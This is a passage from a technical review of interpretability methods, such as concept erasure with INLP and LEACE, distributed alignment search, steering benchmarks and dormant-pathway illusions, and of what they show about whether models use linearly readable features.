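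Erasing parts of speech also led the model to make the kind of mistakes you would expect, such as replacing "and" with "rotate" in one sentence. With the words hidden, erasing the 12 tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

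The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. Removing random directions reduced accuracy almost as much as INLP did, and giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 74%, so INLP must have removed a lot of other information too.

### A re-test with smaller erasures

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on three of the properties, comparing INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer directions. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

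| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions INLP found. The control was not a fair match, so this result can't be read in the usual way, as a lack of evidence that BERT uses those properties. INLP made 779 projections for grammatical relations, and 779 random directions almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so the control deleted the entire activation. INLP's own directions overlap, so they remove fewer dimensions. In the version with hidden words, 738 of them reduced the number of dimensions the activations spanned by only 425.

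Mean projection and LEACE deleted 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage from deleting the real ones is much better evidence that BERT's output layer uses these properties. But the random directions weren't matched to the real ones in variance, and directions between class means probably have more of it.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 14.6 percentage points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, although a new probe scored 14.3% after either method. The larger drop with mean projection presumably comes from other information that it removes. Even a successful erasure therefore doesn't measure exactly how much a model relies on a concept.

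### Parity and permutations

Jiang applied the same approach to small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the concept is the answer itself. One is parity, the odd-or-even task mentioned earlier. In the permutation task, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network outputs which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open, up to ten.

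Jiang trained five kinds of network, each with four layers and 128-dimensional activations, four times per task. Besides transformers, they included two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang measured damage as the share of above-chance accuracy that a network lost:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

Projecting out the probe direction reduced performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%, but a new probe could still read the answer almost perfectly.

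Jiang then ran INLP for up to 100 steps, and compared the result with deleting equally many random directions.

| Task (chance) | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss from erasure | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (50%) | Transformer | 96 | 66% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| | Mamba | 72 | 51% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| | LSTM | 100 | 86% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
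| | GRU | 100 | 65% | 77.9% | 2.4% |
| Permutations (17%) | Transformer | 96 | 19% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| | Mamba | 97 | 22% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| | LSTM | 100 | 56% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| | GRU | 100 | 35% | 85.3% | 2.8% |

In nine of the ten cases, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while random deletions reduced it by at most 4%. Jiang concludes that the networks had been using the readable representations all along, and that the near-zero losses came from the single-direction method.

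Part of the contrast follows from where Jiang made the edit, which was the last layer for every network except the GRU. Only a final rescaling and the output layer come after that, and the output layer has to extract the same answer as the probe. If no linear probe can find the answer in the last activation, the output layer will usually fail too. The experiment shows that deleting one direction can miss information a network needs, but it is weaker evidence about whether networks use decodable information they are not trained to output.

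The erasure was also often incomplete. In seven of the ten cases, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost 96.5% on parity even though a new probe could still recover the answer with 86% accuracy. Its output layer evidently relied on the deleted directions and could not use the information that remained. This loss is ambiguous in the same way as a loss from deleting a single direction.

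A more direct erasure would have avoided much of this. Parity has two classes, so by the theorem about class means, deleting only one direction is enough to erase it. Erasing permutations requires deleting at most five.

In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 51.4% accuracy, and the network itself lost no accuracy. This was the only run in which the erasure succeeded and the network could still do the task.

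The result is strange for the last layer, where little computation remains. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form, such as the length of the activation, and the final rescaling could then have made it readable again. The refitted probe may also have missed a weak linear signal. Jiang does not treat the run as evidence of something special about Mamba, because results also varied widely between runs elsewhere.

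### Brackets

The transformer mentioned earlier, which lost close to a third of its accuracy on brackets, is one of the better-controlled cases of a probe direction affecting behaviour. Jiang also deleted random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe direction, to within 20%. Across all the tasks and networks tested this way, those deletions reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the amount of variance removed cannot explain the transformer's loss.

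The exact size of the single-direction effect is less certain because an appendix reports losses of 64% to 69% on brackets and 19% to 32% on parity, while the main text reports smaller losses. The comparison with random directions has the same outcome in both.

For brackets, Jiang made the larger erasures in earlier layers, so the result was less inevitable than on the other two tasks. INLP reached the 100-direction limit every time, and deleting 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional activation caused losses of 31% to 64%. In a fairer comparison with 32 directions, the transformer lost 83%, against 4% for random directions, and the two versions of Mamba lost 56% and 67%, against 3% and 1%. The gap was smaller for the LSTM, which lost 57%, against 28%.

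None of these erasures was complete. Even after 100 deletions, new probes identified the number of open brackets with 31% to 45% accuracy, where chance is 9%.

### The most readable layer and the most fragile layer

Jiang repeated the experiments on pretrained language models after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The models' activations have 768 dimensions, and INLP could delete up to 256 directions. Accuracy fell to chance in only four of the 16 runs. On parity, INLP removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while deleting random directions removed about 2% and 1%. On brackets, deleting random directions alone removed 42% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy, so its 92% loss under INLP is less informative.

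Jiang also projected out the probe direction at each layer separately. On brackets, the probe was most accurate at one layer, but removing that layer's probe direction did less damage than removing the direction at another layer.

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
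| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Removing a random direction at layer 7 of Pythia-160M caused a loss of only 0.4%, so here too the model clearly depended on a probe direction. The losses at the most fragile layers had standard deviations of about 20 percentage points across four runs, so it is uncertain exactly which layer is the most fragile.

Jiang says the most readable and most fragile layers differ in every pretrained model in the study, but this holds only for brackets. On parity and permutations, Pythia-160M's last layer was both the most readable and the most fragile. In Mamba-130M, the single-direction loss on those tasks was less than three times the random control's at every layer.

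In BERT, the order is reversed, and the layer most sensitive to erasure comes after the layers from which probes read parts of speech best. *LEACE* reports a version of amnesic probing that erases parts of speech from one layer at a time. The erasure had only a mild effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Because either order can occur, a researcher who chooses a layer by probe accuracy and tests only there could miss the effect.

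### Instructions in robot controllers

The same information can be necessary in one situation and almost irrelevant in another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The prompts included correct, empty and negated instructions. In the late layers of every model that takes instructions, a linear probe could identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy.

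The robots' behaviour often depended on the prompt much less than this suggests. When the scene made the task obvious, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of simulated trials with an empty prompt, compared with 100% with the correct one. In scenes that allowed several tasks, it succeeded in only 12% of trials with an empty prompt, compared with 98% with the correct one. Someone who ran an erasure experiment only on the first kind of scene could easily conclude that the model ignores instructions.

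Grant and colleagues also tested which activations control movement. They recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into two of its layers during another. This made a physical robot arm carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. Random vectors of the same length did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 trials.

The random control rules out general disruption as the explanation. But copying an activation replaces every direction at once, so the test cannot show that the model needs any particular probe direction.

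### Correlated features

Erasing a concept can also damage a model that never used it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, g for a person's gender and t for their profession. Each is 1 or −1, and they are equal for 80% of people. A classifier predicts profession from t alone.

The average of t is 0.6 when g is 1 and −0.6 when g is −1, so the mean difference points along (1, 0.6). Projecting it out changes the profession coordinate to

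t′ = 0.74t − 0.44g.

After the edit, the classifier's score depends on gender, which it didn't before. For the 80% of people whose g and t agree, the size of the score falls from 1 to about 0.3, so a small amount of noise is more likely to change the classifier's answer. LEACE makes a smaller edit overall but has the same problem, because it replaces t with t − 0.6g. Any complete linear erasure of gender has to change t, because the average of t differs between the gender groups.

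*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a related result for INLP. Even if gender alone separates the two groups perfectly, a maximum-margin probe will give some weight to profession if that increases the distance between the boundary and the nearest activations. INLP then deletes part of the profession coordinate along with gender.

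To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on data where a concept did not help with the task. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a classifier can learn to rely on negation. They prevented this by using training examples in which negation was either always present or always absent. They then used INLP to erase negation, with probes trained on data where negation and contradiction were correlated.

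Erasing negation should have made no difference, but the classifier's accuracy fell to that of random guessing unless the data used for the erasure had no correlation between negation and contradiction. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

Stopping INLP earlier did not reliably help. In an artificial task, a classifier detected number words in sentences, and the researchers erased sentence length. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than before the erasure.

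Removing random directions is a poor control for this problem, because it is less likely to remove the correlated features a model needs. Giving the erased label back to the model is more useful. If erasing gender has also damaged information about profession that the model needs, the gender label can restore only what gender predicts about profession. It is better still to use data in which gender and profession are independent.

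### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores for two of these problems. Completeness measures whether an edit removed the intended concept, and selectivity measures whether it left another concept alone. Both scores rely on separate validation probes trained on unedited activations.

For a concept with two values, a complete removal should make the validation probe give each a probability of 50%. If it gives one of them a probability p, the completeness is

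1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

Selectivity compares a validation probe's probabilities for the other concept before and after the edit, and is 1 if they don't change.

The experiments tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), and selectivity measured their effect on the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "keys". The table gives the results at BERT's final layer.

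| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep, which switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 |

A completeness score does not show how much information remains after an edit. Suppose an edit removes grammatical number completely, but the old validation probe now assigns "singular" a probability of about 83% in every sentence. Completeness would be 0.33, which looks like a serious failure, even though the probe's output no longer distinguishes singular from plural. A refit check would reveal that the information is gone, because a new probe would do no better than chance.

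Canby and colleagues suspect that the scores are low because the validation probes were never trained on activations without grammatical number. Ordinary English sentences don't produce such activations, whereas an activation switched from singular to plural resembles those from real sentences. They consider this a general problem with removing concepts and recommend switching them instead. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

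The model's later layers were not trained on such activations either, so some of the damage may come from how unusual the activations are, even when the erasure is complete and selective.

### Recovery and self-repair in later layers

A small effect can be misleading too, because later layers may rebuild the concept. Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the input words were unmasked and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers could presumably recover the part of speech from other information about the word. After erasures in the second half of the network, later probes lost 17 to 46 points.

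A model's output can also change little because other components offset the damage, an effect known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another changed its output to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect for individual attention heads across ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

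Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are active all the time, rather than switching on when something breaks. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, for a net effect of 6. Removing the first neuron's signal also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, as if the second neuron had repaired 4 points of damage.

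They tested this in four language models that judged factual statements. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of the true-or-false signal from those neurons, using a scale λ on which 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of other neurons and directions later in the network. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. A component that always opposes the signal should instead follow a straight line,

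E = a + γλ,

with a negative slope γ.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the contributions at λ = ½ and −½, depending on the model. These two points lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit too. The researchers chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to the rest of the network.

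Projecting out a direction may change the output only slightly because other parts of the model continuously oppose the direction's contribution. The small change is then the direction's real net effect, although its direct contribution is larger. The change may also be small because the model has a backup, in which case it may rely on the direction whenever it is available and use another route only after the deletion. Scaling the direction to several strengths between normal and zero, and measuring the output at each, can help distinguish the two cases. Full deletion measures the output only at zero.

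## Directions fitted to their effect on the output

Many probes can predict a concept equally well and still point in different directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that only an intervention can show which of these directions, if any, the model uses. A researcher can also choose a direction by its effect on the output from the start.

### Interchange interventions

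The swap that Roger used on GPT-J is an interchange intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as "The authors near the senators", and store its activation h_source at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on a base text, such as "The author near the senators", as far as the same layer, where its activation is h_base.
3. Give h_base the source's coordinate along a direction v: h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v)v.
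4. Let the model finish, and check whether it now predicts "are" instead of "is".

To swap several perpendicular directions at once, repeat step 3 for each of them.

A projection gives every activation the same coordinate along the direction, so you can only check whether the model gets worse. A swap should produce a specific new answer, which random damage is unlikely to do. The swapped-in coordinate also occurs in real text, although it may never occur there together with the rest of h_base.

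### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns v from such swaps. The network's weights stay frozen, and only v changes:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Swap along v for a batch of base and source texts.
3. Measure how far the outputs are from the intended ones, for instance with the loss −log p("are").
4. Follow the gradient of this loss back through the later layers to v, adjust v, and rescale it to length one.
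5. Repeat until the loss stops falling, then test v on new pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which a learned transformation divides the activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that does not affect behaviour.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and found perfect alignments in two small experiments, one on equality and one on whether one word's meaning entails another's. The entailment representation consisted of separate representations of the words, so a swap can work perfectly on a combination of simpler features.

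As with Roger's swaps in GPT-J, a small swap changes the output by about (Δ·v)(g·v), where Δ is h_source − h_base and g is the gradient of the output. DAS therefore favours directions that point partly along Δ and partly along g. For a single pair of texts, the best unit vector lies exactly halfway between Δ and g. Its effect is

‖Δ‖‖g‖(1 + cos θ)/2,

where θ is the angle between Δ and g. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by ‖Δ‖‖g‖cos θ, which is never more. If Δ and g are perpendicular, swapping everything does nothing, but swapping along the best direction still has an effect. DAS can therefore find a direction that controls the output even where the model makes no use of the difference.

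### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues used DAS as a reference for judging probes. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people, and took the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8. The model's next token is the digit of the decade. They summarized its prediction as the expected decade,

Σ d·P(d),

where P(d) is the probability of digit d among the ten digits.

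Replacing the coordinate of someone born in the 1920s with that of someone born in the 1980s should move the expected decade from about 2 to about 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the true decade of the person whose coordinate was swapped in. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes and chose the penalty with the lowest intervention loss, while DAS minimized that loss directly.

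| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalized probe predicted birth years best on its own training data, but swapping along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The DAS direction controlled the answer best but was the worst predictor of birth years. A linear readout along it explains only 31% of their variance.

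This probe does much worse on new people, while the ridge probe's error stays at about 0.28. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have revealed the problem.

The ridge probe does not simply follow the variance, since it largely ignores the far more variable first principal component.

The unpenalized direction may have no effect because activations hardly vary along it. A typical swap moves the activation by √(2 × variance), which is 0.2 along this direction and 4.1 along the DAS direction. Later layers might respond to a larger movement, but the variation that does occur has no noticeable effect on the output.

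The researchers also checked whether the probe's weights contained a useful combination of components. They restricted DAS to the 100 components with the largest weights, and it found no direction that affected the output. These components held only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check did not cover the other 65%.

Of the 4,096 principal components, 120 had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, compared with about 11 expected by chance. So roughly a hundred components seem to carry real information about birth year, and an unpenalized probe can fit little but noise in most of the others.

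Even DAS gave only partial control over the answer. The square root of the loss, which gives a typical error in decades, falls from 3.7 without a swap to 2.7 with the ridge direction and 2.5 with DAS. If the birth decades were evenly spread, a model that always answered 4.5 would have a loss of 8.25, or a typical error of about 2.9 decades, so both directions only modestly beat a constant answer. Some of the remaining error may come from people whose birth years Llama does not know. Swapping the whole activation would help show how much, but the paper does not report that test.

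### A network with a known correct answer

The second experiment used a small transformer trained on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states, here three, and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities, called the belief, are all that is needed to predict the next symbol as well as possible, so the correct output after any change of belief is known exactly.

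The transformer has four layers and 64-dimensional activations. Emneby and colleagues used all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight symbols. To test the probes, they made the smallest edit that changed the probe's reading to a chosen belief, rather than copying coordinates from a source. The three probabilities add up to one, so each method finds a plane rather than a single direction.

| Plane | Error in predicting the belief | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle from DAS |
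|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

Testing on held-out sequences did not reveal the problem here. The unpenalized probe had an error of 0.0004 on them, against 0.0049 for the ridge probe, yet steering with the unpenalized probe had virtually no effect.

The shortest edit that changes a one-dimensional probe's output by δ has length δ/‖w‖, where w is the probe's weight vector. If the weights are very large, a tiny edit completely changes the probe's output while the rest of the network receives almost the same activation.

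One component held 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight, but its variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, which is probably rounding error. The researchers took the activations at a normalization step that subtracts the average of the coordinates, which leaves one direction with no real variation. The experiment is still a clear case of a probe that generalizes but whose direction doesn't affect the model's output, though removing directions with essentially zero variance before fitting might have prevented some of the problem.

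The experiments cover only regression probes in one toy network and one language model. Roger, by contrast, found that penalizing his classifier's weights made no difference. Choosing the penalty by intervention also requires knowing what the output should be after each edit.

### Too little and too much penalty

As the penalty increased, the intervention loss in Llama first fell and then rose. The angle between the ridge and DAS directions followed the same pattern.

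With a very strong penalty, the probe also picks up whatever happens to accompany birth year in the data, as the mean difference does for a two-class concept. Suppose a model uses a coordinate c with a gap of 1 between "she" and "he" sentences. The "she" sentences in the dataset also happen to be more formal, which shifts a high-variance coordinate x by 3. The mean difference is then (3, 1) in the coordinates (x, c), about 72° from the direction the model uses. Projecting it out changes c to

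c′ = 0.9c − 0.3x.

On the original dataset, the gap in c′ is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, as the theorem about class means requires. On other text, where formality does not differ by gender, 90% of the gap remains. Someone who tested the deletion on that text could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on c.

One remedy is to whiten the activations, or rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction within each class. A milder version removes only the component with the most within-class variance before computing the mean difference. In this example, that would remove x and leave the correct direction. If the angle between the directions computed with and without whitening is large, a high-variance feature may dominate the mean difference.

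But the whitened direction is not necessarily better. In the earlier example with a loud and a quiet coordinate, removing the loud one would discard most of the difference that network A used. Full whitening also gives the same direction as the unpenalized probe, because the mean difference between whitened activations, converted into weights on the original activations, is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Choosing between the whitened and unwhitened directions requires an intervention.

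### CausalGym

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) had already compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, they fitted the directions on 400 examples and tested swaps on 100 others, using pairs like "author" and "authors".

Their score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the source's word over the base's word. They took the highest score from any place in the sentence at each layer and averaged these scores over the layers. They also ran a control task that replaced the intended words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". The table gives the results for Pythia-1B.

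| Direction | Effect | Effect relative to the control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Logistic probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An effect of 3.66 multiplies the odds by about 39. Logistic probes had a clear effect in this test and did slightly better than the mean difference, whereas Roger found the opposite order in GPT-J. His results therefore do not show that interventions along probe directions generally fail.

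Linear discriminant analysis, however, was barely better than a random direction. It uses the formula for an unpenalized probe, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and 400 sentences are far too few to estimate the covariance matrix of a 2,048-dimensional activation. Arora and colleagues do not explain the result, but it is what you would expect if noise in low-variance directions dominated the weights. They tried two settings for the logistic probe and reported the better one.

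DAS had by far the largest effect, but much of it disappeared in the comparison with the control task. Because DAS is fitted to the model's output, it could also learn to make the model produce "dog" or "give". It found directions with an effect even in an untrained model. A high score on the training objective is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found a variable the model uses.

### AxBench

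Swaps in CausalGym use coordinates that occur in real sentences, whereas steering adds the direction multiplied by a strength the researcher chooses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and detection on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For detection, each method had to recognize passages containing the concept. For steering, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

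| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. The first principal component was much worse than the probe at detecting concepts but about as good at steering.

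Detection was an easy test, since a classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached 0.914. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept and the Gemma models wrote those without it, so a probe could also have learned to distinguish their writing styles. The mean difference would also include this difference in style.

ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make passages containing the concept more likely. It steered better than any other single direction. The vector trained only for its effect on the output gave the worst result in the table, so fitting a direction to its effect is not enough to make it work on new instructions. However, the strengths Wu and colleagues tried may not have suited this vector, because it was the only learned one whose length they did not fix.

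Sparse autoencoders scored only 0.165 on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since got much better results by choosing features with labelled examples, filtering them by a measure of their effect on the output, and tuning the strength for each one. The features then steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

A sparse autoencoder uses encoder weights to detect a feature and a separate decoder direction to add it to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen justify steering with the decoder direction by Haufe and colleagues' argument that the weights that detect a signal need not point along it.

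### Dormant pathways

A probe can find a direction that carries a concept and has no effect. The opposite error is also possible: a swap can change the output as intended along a direction the model does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

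The network uses only the third unit. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along v changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The difference between the two inputs in the first unit has activated the second, while the third keeps its base value. In the first two units alone, Δ = (4, 0) and g = (0, 2) are perpendicular and v lies halfway between them, so by the earlier formula it is the best direction there.

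Projecting out v also fails to reveal the mistake. Setting the coordinate along v to zero changes the hidden units to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. This makes v look necessary as well as sufficient, but the output is zero only because the projection puts −x/2 in the dormant unit, whose contribution of −x cancels the x from the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads send a signal about the order of the names through the residual stream to later heads, which then copy the correct name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 appeared to contribute almost nothing.

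They used DAS to fit a direction for the order of the names, once inside that block and once in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's average logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| Swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
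| Feed-forward block: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward block: readable part of the DAS direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part of the DAS direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The block converts 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions in the hidden units have no effect on its output. Removing a direction's components along these leaves its readable part. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later component, so the researchers instead defined the readable part as whatever the three main name-copying heads could read.

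Inside the block, swapping one direction had a sizeable effect, even though swapping everything slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block ignores. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, however, the effect remained in both comparisons. The DAS direction there also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention, which they had computed without DAS.

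### The reply and the tests

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions, because they think the directions reflect how the network represents information. They also argue that the test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the obvious place to find x is the third unit, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the unreadable part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder preserves only 20% of the effect.

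That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If you rescale it to a unit vector, as an ordinary swap requires, it preserves the whole effect. So does the readable part of the misleading direction, because both point along (0, 2, 1). The copying network has only one output, so this test can't distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream.

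Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. They note that if the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, this counts as a 50% reduction in preference, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so one that moves the logits halfway can matter without changing any answers by itself. The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, swaps succeeded 4% of the time inside the block and 70% in the residual stream.

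For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a single pair of facts at a time, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues also object that a direction trained this way can simply make the model return the other answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the misleading direction for name order had been tested on new names and sentence templates.

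The most useful check is to swap the whole activation. If that has no effect but swapping only the part along one direction has a large effect, the direction has probably activated a dormant pathway. Two parts of the activation might instead both carry the concept and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same pattern should appear in almost any feed-forward block between two communicating components. A second check is whether the readable part of the direction varies with the concept in normal runs.

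They also recommend running DAS in the residual stream, because the earlier layers' output cannot reach a later layer at the same token without passing through the swap. This makes dormant pathways less likely, but the formula with Δ and g applies there too.

Emneby and colleagues say they limited the risk in Llama by copying only coordinates that the source activations had. This is not enough, because in the copying network the swapped coordinate also came from a real activation, yet the second unit takes a value it never normally has.

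The agreement with the ridge probe is better evidence. Activations along a dormant direction do not vary with birth year, so a ridge probe gives that direction almost no weight. If half of a DAS direction's squared length were dormant, it would be at least 45° from any such probe. The actual angle is 26.3°, so at most about a fifth of its squared length could be dormant.

### Effects without accurate probes

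A dormant direction can change the output even though no probe could read the concept from it. Swapping one real activation for another can also change the output, even when a probe does poorly on them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The network divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and makes its prediction from an additional summary token.

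In one experiment, researchers took an image with two objects and removed one of them. The remaining object looked the same in both images. When they copied its activation in a middle layer from the two-object image into the one-object image, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The reverse copy changed the answer from 2 to 1. Linear probes could not accurately read the total count from object tokens in the middle layers.

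In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on object tokens, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. By the middle layers, the probes could read the summary token just as easily, yet swapping it affected the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still copying information from the objects into the summary token, which would overwrite an early edit.

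The middle-layer object tokens must contain something about the count, since copying them from a different image changed the model's answer. The probes' low accuracy could mean that this information is faint or nonlinear. The probes also had the harder task of identifying the exact number from one to ten. The information does seem imprecise. When an image had lost two of its three objects, copying the remaining object's tokens from the original image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. These experiments swapped whole tokens, so they do not identify a direction that the model uses but a linear probe cannot read.

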